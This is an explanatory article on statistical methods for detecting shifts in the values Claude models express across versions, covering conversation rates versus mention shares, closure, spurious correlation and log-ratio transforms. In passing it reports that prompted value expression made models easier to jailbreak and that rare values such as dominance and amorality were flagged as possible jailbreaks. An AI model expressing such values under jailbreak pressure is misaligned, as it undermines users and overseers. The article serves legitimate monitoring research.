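# Detecting shifts in the values a language model expresses across versions and deployments

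## What is a model's value profile, and what counts as a shift?

Many of the questions people ask large language models have no single right answer, such as whether to leave a job, how to word an apology or how to split an inheritance. Any useful reply gives some considerations more weight than others. Advice about leaving a job, for example, may put financial security, personal growth or the family's wishes first. A consideration that shows in a model's answer in this way is an *expressed value*, and a model's *value profile* is the list of how often each such value appears in one setting. *Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic's 2026 comparison of three models, also uses the term "value profile". Companies replace their models with new versions several times a year. To detect a shift, an analyst compares profiles from two releases, two periods or two groups of users. The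 profiles nearly always differ somewhat, and the analyst works out why.

### What a labeller can see

The basic measurement comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration, meaning one about what is good or worth doing, that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. In the study, a language model working from a written prompt judged this from the conversation alone. That model and its prompt together make up the *labeller*.

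One of their worked examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asks the assistant to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant sets out the views of scholars on both sides and recommends asking a qualified one. The labeller returned four values: epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In another conversation, the assistant writes shorter product titles for a user's shop that sells fake food. Here the labeller returned helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. The assistant never mentions clarity, but the labeller inferred it from the way the assistant did the job. The researchers intended this, since they wanted to include values that show in a model's choices as well as those it puts into words. Under a stricter prompt, which limited the labeller to explicit statements,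 the product-title conversation yielded no values.

An expressed value is therefore a property of an output, as a particular labeller reads it. Whether the model holds that value is a separate question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a prayer. Religious devotion plainly guides the text, so it fits their definition, but they doubt that anyone can attribute it to the model.

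A label also doesn't show what happened inside the network. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examined this by having models answer 26,334 opening questions from real conversations, both without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and with one that told the model to prioritise a given value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers compared the models' internal activity for answers that did and didn't. The patterns for trained-in and prompted expression overlapped, but each also had a component of its own. The component specific to prompted expression made models more obedient to instructions in general, even in tests of jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safeguards. Two answers can therefore get the same label through partly different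 internal processes, and a model's value profile could stay the same while those processes changed.

A model's stated values don't always match its behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' answers to the PVQ-40, a standard forty-item questionnaire on personal values, with their choices in concrete scenarios and found only a modest correspondence. Humans showed the same gap. The wider evidence is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites several studies in which stated and actual behaviour differed, and several in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings. Questionnaires may be useful, but they can't replace examining how a model actually responds.

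### From 700,000 conversations to five categories

Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations that free and paying users had on Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them.

To filter the conversations, the researchers first had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each one on a four-level scale, from questions with a checkable answer ("What's the capital of France?") to questions whose answers depend entirely on the person asking ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). They kept the upper two levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of those rated. Their percentages therefore describe subjective conversations, not all of Claude's traffic, and a stricter filter would change the denominator of each percentage.

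Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and labeled the values it found in one to four words each, without a fixed list to choose from. It found an average of 4.0 values per conversation, and none in only 1.4% of conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only totals, never these users' conversations, and the system dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations. The remaining list of 3,307 distinct values therefore excludes the rarest ones.

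A list that long is hard to read, so the researchers arranged it as a *value tree*, with specific values under broader ones. Software converted each label into a string of numbers representing its meaning and grouped labels with similar numbers. A language model proposed broader headings for each group, merged duplicates, assigned every value to a heading, and then renamed the headings to fit the values assigned to them. Repeating this procedure on the headings produced the next level up. The finished tree has three levels above the individual values, with 266, 26 and 5 clusters. The researchers edited the names by hand. They also chose the number of top-level categories in advance, so that number is not a finding about Claude.

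The table shows the most common values and the top-level categories. The entries marked "about" come from simple arithmetic on the published figures.

| | Share of conversations in which it appears | Share of all value mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | about 5.9% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | about 5.7% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | about 4.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | about 4.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | about 3.6% |
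| Practical values | not published | 31.4% |
| Epistemic values | not published | 22.2% |
| Social values | not published | 21.4% |
| Protective values | not published | 13.9% |
| Personal values | not published | 11.1% |

Frequencies drop quickly after the five most common values. Efficiency, the sixth, appears in 6.6% of conversations. Three quarters of the values occur less than 0.04% of the time. If that percentage refers to conversations, each of these values appears in fewer than about 125 of the more than 300,000 sampled.

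### Two denominators

The first column of the table gives *conversation rates*, the fraction of all conversations in which each value appeared. One conversation can show several values, so these rates have no fixed total. The top five alone add up to 94.6%. The second column gives *mention shares*, the fraction of all the values the labeller wrote down that fell in each category. These shares must add up to 100%, and the five categories do.

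Practical values are about five times as common as helpfulness, even though their reported figures are 31.4% and 23.4%, because the first is a share of all value mentions and the second is a share of conversations. At 4.0 mentions per conversation, 100 conversations contain about 400 mentions. Helpfulness accounts for 23.4 of these, or 5.9%, and practical values account for about 126. The same conversion agrees with another published figure. The rates for the top five values add up to 94.6%, which divided by 4.0 gives 23.7%, and Huang and colleagues report that these five values make up nearly 24% of all occurrences.

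The conversion works for a single value because a labeller has no reason to list the same value twice in one conversation, but it fails for a category because a conversation can contain several values from the same category. The 126 practical mentions could be spread over almost every conversation or concentrated in 31 of the hundred, with about four in each, and the mention share would be 31.4% either way. Only the raw labels for each conversation could show how the mentions were distributed.

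The share of conversations that contain a value is easy to confuse with that value's share of all value expressions. In Anthropic's summary of its study *Values in the wild*, the caption to the value tree describes the five category figures as percentages of conversations. The paper describes them as percentages of all instances of value expression, and the paper must be right. If the caption were correct, a conversation would count once for every category it touched. Because the five figures add up to 100% and 98.6% of conversations contain at least one value, hardly any conversation could then contain values from two categories. That is very hard to believe when a typical conversation contains four values. An analyst who compared last year's figure from the caption with a true count of conversations this year would find a large shift in Claude's values that came entirely from the caption's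 error.

### Why two profiles differ

Even when two value profiles use the same denominator, they can differ because of chance, the users, the labelling, the settings or the model. Of these, only chance can be handled with standard statistical tools.

A sample is one of many that could have been drawn, and another would give slightly different rates. *Sampling error* is the gap between the sample rate and the true rate due to chance. For a rate *p* in *n* independent conversations, its typical size, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For helpfulness, at 23.4% of 308,210 conversations, the standard error is 0.08 of a percentage point. A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to either side of the sample rate, so here it runs from roughly 23.25% to 23.55%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*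 that if such intervals were computed repeatedly from valid samples, 95% of them would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

Huang and colleagues drew a second sample between 27 February and 6 March, only from the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Helpfulness appeared in 22.3% of its subjective conversations, compared with 24.0% for 3.5 Sonnet. The *effect size*, meaning how big the difference is, is 1.7 percentage points, a relative fall of about 7%. With about 300,000 conversations in each sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 1.9 points.

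The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the two groups. Here the gap is about sixteen standard errors wide, so the p-value is extremely small.

A small p-value is not conclusive evidence of a shift. It does not measure the size of a difference. Wasserstein and Lazar warn in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and samples of deployment data are very large. The calculation also assumes both that the models do not differ and that the two sets of conversations are otherwise alike. As Greenland and colleagues put it, a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, and a very small one does not show which assumption was wrong. It is better to report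 an estimate with its interval. According to a 2026 review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with bare significance tests, though many still overstate what an interval guarantees.

The Sonnet comparison assumes that the conversations are alike, which is doubtful because the samples come from different weeks. The difference in conversations is clearer with Claude 3 Opus, which Huang and colleagues sampled in the same week as 3.7 Sonnet. Helpfulness appeared in only 10.5% of its subjective conversations, less than half the rate for 3.7 Sonnet, but people were using Opus for other things. The largest group of tasks was writing complete academic papers (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%), and 62.1% of Opus conversations passed the subjectivity filter, compared with 43.1% for 3.7 Sonnet.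 Some of the gap in helpfulness probably reflects this difference in *user mix*, the blend of people, tasks, topics and languages that a model receives.

The labelling can also differ. The 2025 labeller generated its own labels, whereas the one in Anthropic's 2026 comparison marked each of 339 listed values as present or absent. Running the same conversations through both would produce two different profiles of the same model. A reworded prompt or a newer labelling model could cause smaller differences that are harder to notice.

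Results also depend on the settings, meaning the system prompt and, more generally, the job the model has been given. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made five models choose between pairs of options, sometimes as a bare question and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They used choices between outcomes to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. The median change in these rates between contexts was a factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) made far less difference than changing the context. Forced choices are not ordinary conversation, so the factor doesn't carry over to value profiles, but an unchanged model clearly can give different results in a different job.

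If two versions of a model respond differently to the same inputs in the same setting, the difference comes from the model itself. This is a *behaviour change*, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether a model's values have shifted.

### When a shift is meaningful

A shift is meaningful if it is large enough to matter for a stated purpose and is not explained by chance or by changes in the users or the labelling. A new system prompt can produce a meaningful shift, because people with the same questions get different answers. Anyone who wants to attribute the shift to a new release also has to rule out changes in settings such as the system prompt.

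The purpose has to be stated because no single threshold suits every value. A fall of 1.7 points in helpfulness, or 17 conversations in a thousand, is probably too small to matter to someone who wants to know whether 3.7 Sonnet is still broadly the same assistant. (The two Sonnets share eight of their ten most common values.) Huang and colleagues also found a few values that Anthropic had certainly not trained for, such as dominance and amorality, most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations each, or around thirty in the whole sample. If one of these doubled, the change would be a hundredth of a percentage point, invisible in any chart of the profile. But the researchers passed such cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, and a safety team would want to know about the doubling. It is best to set the threshold before looking at the results, since almost any difference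 can be made to sound important afterwards.

By this standard, the drop in helpfulness between the two Sonnets does not yet count as a shift. Chance can't explain the drop, but it might have occurred because the two models were measured in different weeks, with different users.

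## Why can one value's share fall when the model expresses it as often as before?

The helpfulness figures for the two Sonnets were conversation rates. If Huang and colleagues had compared mention shares instead, the share for helpfulness could have fallen even if the newer model expressed it as often as the older one. Mention shares are fractions of one total, so a value's share can change when any value in the profile becomes more or less common.

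### One rise, three apparent falls

Suppose a labeller finds 1,000 value mentions in every 1,000 conversations with a model. (The real figure in 2025 was about 4,000.) The values belong to four groups. The next version of the model expresses protective values, such as caution and harm prevention, three times as often, and nothing else changes.

| | Mentions per 1,000 conversations, old version | Mentions per 1,000 conversations, new version | Share, old version | Share, new version |
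|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 400 | 400 | 40% | 33.3% |
| Epistemic | 300 | 300 | 30% | 25% |
| Social | 200 | 200 | 20% | 16.7% |
| Protective | 100 | 300 | 10% | 25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

Practical, epistemic and social values each lose a sixth of their share, although the model expresses them as often as before. The total number of mentions grew from 1,000 to 1,200, so each of these groups keeps 1,000/1,200, or five sixths, of its old share. The cause is *closure*, which *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis* (Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado, 2011) defines as rescaling a list of positive amounts so that they add up to a fixed total, such as 1 or 100%. The result is a *composition*, a set of parts that carry only relative information.

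The sizes of the changes in share are also misleading. Practical values drop by 6.7 percentage points and social values by only 3.3, purely because practical values started with a larger share. Protective mentions tripled, but their share grew only two and a half times. Someone who saw only the last two columns might well report that the new model is more cautious and less practical. They would be wrong about "less practical", because the model expresses practical values as often as before.

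The shares in the last column would also be the same if protective mentions had stayed at 100 and the model had expressed everything else a third as often. Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis* illustrates this with a planter of water, soil and seed that is half water in the evening and two thirds water by morning. Rain may have added water overnight, or wind may have blown away soil and seed, and the proportions are the same in both cases.

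The effect of closure depends on how large a share the changing value has. In the 2025 Claude profile, practical values accounted for 31.4% of mentions. If those mentions doubled and nothing else changed, every other category would lose 24% of its share. Helpfulness alone accounted for about 5.9%, so if it doubled, each other value would lose less than 6% of its share, and a rare value could double with no visible effect on the others.

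### Why shares correlate negatively

An analyst who computes a profile every week may want to know which values rise and fall together. The usual measure is the *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time and negative when one tends to be above its average while the other is below. A *correlation* is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

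Call the shares *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*_D, where D is the number of values. Their sum is 1 every week. A number that never changes has zero covariance with anything, so the covariance of *x*₁ with the sum of all the shares is zero. Written out term by term, that is

var(*x*₁) + cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) + … + cov(*x*₁, *x*_D) = 0.

The first term, the variance of *x*₁, is positive if the share varies at all. The covariances of *x*₁ with the other shares must therefore add up to a negative number, so at least one of them must be negative, as Aitchison points out in *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions* (1984). The same holds for every other share, so the average covariance between different shares is also negative.

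If all the shares vary by the same amount, the average correlation between them is exactly −1/(D − 1), which depends only on D, the number of values. It is −1 with two values, −1/3 with four, and −1/4 with the five top-level categories of the Claude tree. With all 3,307 values it is about −0.0003, too small to notice. So a correlation of −0.25 between the shares of practical and protective values is no evidence that caution displaces practical help.

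Individual pairs can still have positive correlations, and these can be just as misleading. Suppose that only protective mentions vary from week to week in the invented example. The model then expresses practical and epistemic values at a constant rate, but their shares have a correlation of +1 because both are divided by the same changing total.

The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 and called it *spurious correlation*. He took three unrelated measurements and divided two of them by the third. The two ratios correlate because a large divisor makes both of them small. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the example of three bones of the human skeleton. If someone groups the measurements at random, so that the three bones in each group come from different people, and divides two of the lengths by the third, the ratios will still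 have a correlation of probably about 0.5.

Yule's approximate formula for this correlation is *v*₃² / √((*v*₁² + *v*₃²)(*v*₂² + *v*₃²)), where each *v* is a measurement's standard deviation divided by its mean and *v*₃ belongs to the divisor. It gives 0.5 when all three measurements vary equally relative to their means, and close to zero when the divisor hardly varies. Mention shares differ slightly because the total they are divided by includes the value's own mentions, and this overlap produces the negative correlations.

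Geologists had the most reason to worry, since they usually describe rocks by the percentages of their ingredients. Around 1960 the geologist Felix Chayes began warning colleagues that a fixed total forces some of the correlations between percentages to be negative. In 1966 he and the statistician William Kruskal proposed a test of whether a set of percentages could have come from amounts that varied independently. *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions* (Kork, 1977) concluded that identifying real correlations among the original amounts is essentially impossible, even with many variables and a large sample.

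Aitchison later complained that researchers of this period had studied how closure distorts the standard methods instead of looking for better ones. He presented his own solution in a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982 and in a 1986 book. He argued that a composition contains information only about the relative sizes of its parts, so an analysis should use ratios of parts or, more conveniently, the logarithms of those ratios. In the invented example, the ratio of practical to epistemic mentions is 4 to 3 in both versions, regardless of the number of protective mentions.

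### Dropping values from the list

Correlations between shares also depend on which other parts are in the list. This defect was Aitchison's main reason for turning to ratios.

Aitchison, Barceló-Vidal and Pawlowsky-Glahn, in *Some Comments on Compositional Data Analysis in Archaeometry*, show this with three imaginary soil samples. One scientist records the percentages of animal matter, vegetable matter, mineral matter and water, and gets 10/20/10/60, 20/10/10/60 and 30/30/20/20. Another scientist dries the same samples before measuring them, so the remaining three parts must add up to 100%, and gets 25/50/25, 50/25/25 and 37.5/37.5/25. Both scientists are accurate, but the first finds a correlation of 0.5 between animal and vegetable matter, and the second finds −1. The correlations differ because the third sample contained little water, which raised both its animal and vegetable percentages,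 and drying removed that common boost. The ratio of animal to vegetable matter in each sample is the same for both scientists.

Statisticians call this *subcompositional incoherence*. A subcomposition is a subset of the parts, rescaled to its own total. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, found an example in real data from 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, each broken down into 52 elements. The correlation between lanthanum and yttrium was 0.479 across the full set, but −0.344 when they kept only the nine rare earth elements and rescaled them.

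Value lists have the same problem, because no list contains every value that a model could express. Greenacre (2022), in *The chiPower transformation*, argues that nearly every composition in practice is part of a larger one, and gives the 24 hours of a day as a rare exception. Privacy rules removed the rarest labels from the 2025 Claude data. Another team might study only the ethical values, or leave out the practical ones as uninteresting. Leaving out the practical values would raise the epistemic share from 22.2% to 32.4%, and could reverse the sign of a correlation between epistemic and social values. Printing only the top few shares, so that they add up to less than 100%, doesn't avoid this problem, because an incomplete list of shares is still part of a composition, as Aitchison and colleagues note.

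Researchers disagree about how much this matters for long lists. Aitchison and colleagues consider correlations between raw shares meaningless in any composition. Greenacre and colleagues respond that the textbook examples have very few parts, and that with hundreds or thousands of parts the incoherence can become too small to matter in practice. For value profiles, both positions may be right at different levels of the tree. Correlations among five categories can't be trusted, while those among thousands of individual values are probably distorted much less, provided that no common value drops off the list. Even on a long list, though, a value's share can fall when the model expresses it as often as before. If the model expressed practical values twice as often and all others at the same rate, each of the thousands of other values would lose about a quarter of its share.

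### Do conversation rates escape?

The denominator of a conversation rate doesn't grow when a model expresses more values. If no conversation in the invented example contains two mentions from the same group, the practical rate is 40% in both versions, the epistemic rate 30% and the social rate 20%. Only the protective rate changes, from 10% to 30%. The rates don't have to add up to 100%, so their total rises from 100% for the old version to 120% for the new one.

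This works only if the labeller records every value an answer expresses. Huang and colleagues let their labeller list any number of values, but it averaged only 4.0 per conversation. A long answer probably expresses more than four, so a labeller that stops at around four is picking out the most noticeable ones. If a new version adds a prominent warning, the labeller may add "caution" and drop "clarity", even though the answer is just as clear as before.

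In the extreme case, the labeller would name exactly four different values in every conversation. The conversation rates would then always add up to 400%, so the covariance argument would still apply, with a fixed sum of 4 instead of 1.

The published averages allow a rough check on how close the 2025 labeller came to this. The researchers also had it list the values that users expressed, in the same comma-separated format but under much stricter instructions, which ruled out anything the user had only implied. It found no user values in 54.9% of conversations and an average of 1.48 across all conversations, or about 3.3 for each conversation that had any. The equivalent figure for the model's own values is about 4.1. The two lists are similar in length even though the criteria were very different, which is a little suspicious. Perhaps the labeller tends to write three or four items whenever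 it writes any (the sample format in the prompt was "x, y, z"), though the similarity may also be a coincidence. The spread of the counts would be better evidence than the averages. If nearly every conversation had three to five values, however long the answer, the labeller would almost certainly be leaving out some values to fit others in.

Anthropic's 2026 comparison marks each value as present or absent, so a "yes" for caution doesn't rule out a "yes" for clarity. Earlier answers could still affect later ones, because a language model that works through a long list in one go may say yes less readily after several yeses. An analyst can test for this by asking about a few values on their own, in a sample of the same conversations, and comparing the rates.

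Values can also compete for space within an answer. Three sentences of warnings, for example, may leave less room for encouragement. If warmth becomes rarer for that reason, people really are getting less of it, and a good labeller should detect the decline.

### Ipsative scores

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They call scores *ipsative* when every person's scores add up to the same total, so that each score has meaning only relative to that person's other scores. Some personality tests for job applicants produce such scores by forced choice, in which the applicant repeatedly picks the best-fitting statement from a group of several. Each point for sociability is then a point that can't go to conscientiousness, so an applicant who is very sociable and very conscientious can end up with the same profile as one who is neither. An employer can use the scores to compare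 traits within one applicant, but not to tell which applicant is more conscientious.

Free ratings can become ipsative during analysis. In the PVQ-40, a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, people rate every item independently. For most analyses, Schwartz recommends *centring* the scores, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all items from their score for each value. Suppose someone scores 5 for security, 5 for benevolence and 2 for hedonism. The average is 4, so the centred scores are +1, +1 and −2. A year later, the hedonism score has risen to 5 and the other two haven't changed. The average is now 5 and all three centred scores are 0, so security and benevolence seem to have fallen by a point each.

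Schwartz accepts this drawback because people use rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as important and others hardly anything, so comparing them without centring would mostly measure that difference in style. A similar problem arises with language models. If a new version writes longer answers, the labeller has more text in which to find values, and every count may go up by, say, a third. Conversation rates would then rise for every value, while mention shares would not change. This is an advantage of shares for someone who cares about the model's priorities and not its wordiness.

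### Is a value a relative priority?

A further, principled argument for relative scores is that the word "value" means relative priority. In Schwartz's theory, people rank their values by importance, and the trade-off between competing values guides what they do. Nearly everyone approves of both honesty and kindness, but people differ in which one they put first when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues similarly write that they are interested in values as "operational priorities". On this view, the fall in practical values from 40% to 33.3% correctly shows that practical considerations now make up a smaller part of everything the model brings to a conversation.

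This argument wrongly treats the presence of a value in an answer as evidence of its priority. A labeller can find caution and clarity in the same answer even if neither took priority over the other. In the invented example, users get the same practical advice as before, and some also get a warning. Whether practical considerations have lost priority depends on what the new version does when the advice and the warning conflict, and neither shares nor conversation rates measure that. Forced choices, like those Trhlik and colleagues gave to five models, come closer to measuring priority.

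Mention shares support claims about the make-up of the profile. From the last two columns of the invented example, an analyst can report that protective values rose from a tenth of all mentions to a quarter, and that the ratio of practical to protective mentions fell from 4:1 to 4:3. But the analyst can't conclude from the shares that the model expresses practical values less often, or that caution has displaced them. Nor can the analyst tell how many conversations contained a protective value.

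Publishing the average number of mentions per conversation next to the shares would show whether practical mentions had become rarer. The average is 1.0 for the old version and 1.2 for the new one. Practical mentions make up 40% of the old version's mentions and 33.3% of the new version's, which is 0.4 per conversation in both cases, so they did not become rarer.

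## What do log-ratio transforms fix?

In the invented example, all four shares change between versions, but practical mentions outnumber epistemic ones by 4 to 3 in both. Aitchison built his method on ratios like this one. If a labeller finds *a* mentions of one value, *b* of another and *N* in total, the shares are *a*/*N* and *b*/*N*, and dividing one by the other gives *a*/*b*, which doesn't depend on *N*. Leaving other values off the list changes only *N*, so it doesn't affect the ratio.

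Raw ratios are not symmetric: a tripling gives 3, while a fall to a third gives 0.33. Natural logarithms turn these into +1.10 and −1.10. Swapping A and B changes only the sign of log(A/B), so, as Greenacre notes, log(A/B) and log(B/A) have the same variance, while A/B and B/A do not.

The practical-to-epistemic log-ratio is ln(4/3), or 0.288, in both versions. The protective-to-practical log-ratio rises from ln(1/4) to ln(3/4), an increase of ln 3, or about 1.10. Both results are correct, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of values. Four groups form six pairs, while the 3,307 values in the 2025 Claude data form about 5.5 million. The standard transforms condense these pairs into roughly as many numbers as there are values.

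### One reference value, or the average of all

The *additive log-ratio transform* divides every value by one chosen reference value:

alr(*x*)ᵢ = ln(*x*ᵢ / *x*_ref).

With practical values as the reference, the epistemic and social numbers stay the same and the protective number rises by 1.10. With protective values as the reference, the other three numbers all fall by 1.10. Both descriptions fit the data, so choosing a reference means assuming what stayed the same.

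Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026) repeat the advice to choose a reference that is common, stable and present in every sample in *A Critical Comparison of Handling Zeros in High-Dimensional Compositional Count Data*. For Claude, transparency looks like a candidate because Huang and colleagues found that it varied least from task to task. But it was still hardly stable, with a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times its mean.

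The *centred log-ratio transform* avoids choosing a reference. It divides every value by the geometric mean of all *D* values, which is the *D*th root of their product:

clr(*x*)ᵢ = ln(*x*ᵢ / *g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) = (*x*₁*x*₂…*x*_D)^(1/*D*).

| | Log-ratio to practical, old | Log-ratio to practical, new | Centred, old | Centred, new | Change in centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 0 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.317 | −0.275 |
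| Epistemic | −0.288 | −0.288 | 0.304 | 0.029 | −0.275 |
| Social | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.101 | −0.376 | −0.275 |
| Protective | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.795 | 0.029 | +0.824 |

The model expresses three of the four groups as often as before, but their centred numbers all fall. Tripling one of four values multiplies the geometric mean by the fourth root of 3, or 1.316, so each unchanged group's centred number falls by ln 1.316, or 0.275. The centred transform therefore still spreads one change over every value. In this example it also exaggerates the effect, since the unchanged groups fall by 24% relative to the geometric mean, while their shares fall by only about 17%.

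The size of this false fall depends on the length of the list, not on how common the changed value is. If social values were left out, the centred numbers for practical and epistemic values would fall by 0.366 instead of 0.275. On a list of 3,307 values, tripling one value would lower each of the others by only 0.0003, but doubling a third of the values would lower each of the rest by 0.23.

Greenacre therefore advises against reading centred numbers as measures of individual values. The difference between two centred numbers is reliable, because the geometric mean cancels. For example, practical minus epistemic is 0.288 in both versions.

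Centred numbers also always add up to zero, so the transform replaces the unity-sum constraint with a zero-sum one (*Flexible non-parametric regression models for compositional data*, 2020). A fixed sum makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert, which is a problem for the many statistical methods that need its inverse.

### Aitchison distance

An analyst may want one number for how far apart two whole profiles are. *Aitchison distance* combines the changes in all the pairwise log-ratios:

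*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[ (1/2*D*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) − ln(*y*ᵢ/*y*ⱼ) )² ].

In the example, the three pairs that include protective values change by 1.099 each, and the other three don't change. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 6 × 1.099², or 7.24. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives 0.951.

The straight-line distance between the two sets of centred numbers is also 0.951. The additive transform does not preserve this distance. It puts the two sets 1.10 apart when practical values are the reference and 1.90 apart when protective values are.

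Aitchison distance ignores how common a value is. It would be 0.951 whichever of the four groups had tripled, and on a long list the tripling of a value with thirty mentions counts as much as the tripling of helpfulness. This suits a safety team looking for rare values, but it also makes the distance very noisy. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two independent counts *a* and *b* is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If a value has about 20 mentions in each of two equal samples, chance alone will typically change the logarithm of its count by about 0.3. Three quarters of the Claude list is about 2,480 values, and if they all varied by this much, two samples from the same unchanged model would be about 16 apart. A real tripling of helpfulness, with no other differences, would put two samples only 1.1 apart.

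### Balances on a value tree

*Isometric* log-ratio transforms both preserve Aitchison distance and remove the zero-sum constraint. Egozcue and colleagues proposed them in 2003 to overcome the limits of the two older transforms, according to *Migration studies with a Compositional Data approach* (2022). The transforms describe *D* values with *D* − 1 numbers along perpendicular axes. There are many ways to choose the axes, and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that each choice gives a different isometric transform.

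An arbitrary set of axes is hard to interpret. In 2005 Egozcue and Pawlowsky-Glahn described a way to build readable ones, by splitting the list of values in two, then splitting each part again until every value stands alone. Each split gives one number, a *balance*. *Phylogenetic factorization of compositional data yields lineage-level associations in microbiome datasets* gives the formula for a split between a group *R* of *r* values and a group *S* of *s* values:

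balance = √( *rs*/(*r* + *s*) ) × ln( *g*(*R*)/*g*(*S*) ).

The square root puts balances between groups of different sizes on the same scale. Suppose the first split in the example separates protective values from the other three. The square root is then √(3/4), or 0.866. With this tree, the single change in the model affects only the first balance, which moves from −0.917 to 0.034. This difference of 0.951 is the whole Aitchison distance. The balance of social values against practical and epistemic ones stays at −0.449, and the balance of practical against epistemic values stays at 0.203.

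With another tree, the same change might move more than one balance. If the first split puts practical and epistemic values on one side and social and protective values on the other, that balance changes by 0.549, and the balance between protective and social values changes by 0.777. The distance is still 0.951, since 0.549² + 0.777² = 0.951². In general, when one value changes, every balance on the path from that value to the root of the tree changes, and the others stay the same.

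Biologists use balances in this way to study gut bacteria, taking the splits from the species' evolutionary tree. *A phylogenetic transform enhances analysis of compositional microbiota data* (Silverman, Washburne and colleagues, 2017) applied them to 4,743 samples from 18 sites on the human body. Some splits near the root distinguished the sites, such as one that separated skin from mouth and stool. So did some splits near the tips, where the balance between closely related *Streptococcus* species differed from one part of the mouth to another. The choice of tree doesn't affect distances between samples, and the researchers acknowledge that, without extra weights for branch lengths, any random tree would have done equally well on their benchmarks. They prefer the evolutionary tree because its splits have a biological meaning.

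A value tree can serve the same purpose, but its headings usually have more than two branches, so an analyst has to break each heading into a series of two-way splits. The five top-level Claude categories need four balances, and the whole tree needs 3,306. The first balance could compare practical and epistemic values with social, protective and personal ones. It is best to choose the splits before looking at the results, because a language model and a few researchers made this tree, and another order of splits would be equally defensible.

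Balances between large groups can mislead. *Principal Balances of Compositional Data for Regression and Classification* (2022) notes that several statisticians, including Greenacre, have questioned their use. Suppose a group contains one value with 100 mentions and another with a single mention. If the rare value doubles, the group gains only 1% more mentions, but its geometric mean rises by 41%. The geometric mean would rise by the same 41% if the common value doubled. To learn whether practical values as a whole have become more common relative to protective ones, an analyst should add up the mentions in each category and then take the log-ratio of the totals.

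### Testing two versions

A test needs several profiles from each version to compare the difference between versions with the variation within each. An analyst might divide each version's conversations into 30 pools of 1,000 and calculate every balance in every pool, which gives 30 values of each balance per version. For each balance, a *Wilcoxon rank-sum test* ranks the 60 values from lowest to highest and calculates how often chance alone would produce at least as large a difference in ranks between the versions.

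*Community composition and the environment modulate the population dynamics* compared gut samples in which the bacterium *Bacteroides fragilis* carried a particular system for attacking its neighbours with samples in which it lacked that system. To limit the number of tests, the researchers used only the branch of the tree that covers *Bacteroides* species. They ran the rank-sum test at every split in that branch and held the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of false findings among those reported, to 5%. The equivalent restriction for a value tree would be to test only the branches that matter for a stated purpose, such as protective values.

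*Power-Enhanced Two-Sample Mean Tests for High-Dimensional Compositional Data* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2023) develops a test, based on centred log-ratios, for whether anything in the profile changed. The null hypothesis is that the average logarithms of the underlying amounts are equal in the two groups, up to a constant shared by every value. It therefore still holds if every value rises by the same percentage, as might happen when answers get longer.

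The test combines two statistics. One is the largest difference in any single value, relative to its variability, and works well when only a few values change. The other estimates the sum of all the squared differences and detects small changes across many values. Combining them is sensible because nobody knows in advance which kind of change a new model will bring. A significant result only shows that the profiles differ. The centred numbers can't safely identify which values are responsible, because a change in one value shifts the centred numbers for all of them.

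### Zeros

Zero has no logarithm, so a log-ratio transform is undefined for a value that never appears in a sample. A single absent value also makes the geometric mean zero, so the centred transform fails for every value on the list. Absent values are common in value profiles. A value that appears in under 0.04% of conversations has an expected count below 0.4 in a sample of 1,000, and at least a two-in-three chance of not appearing.

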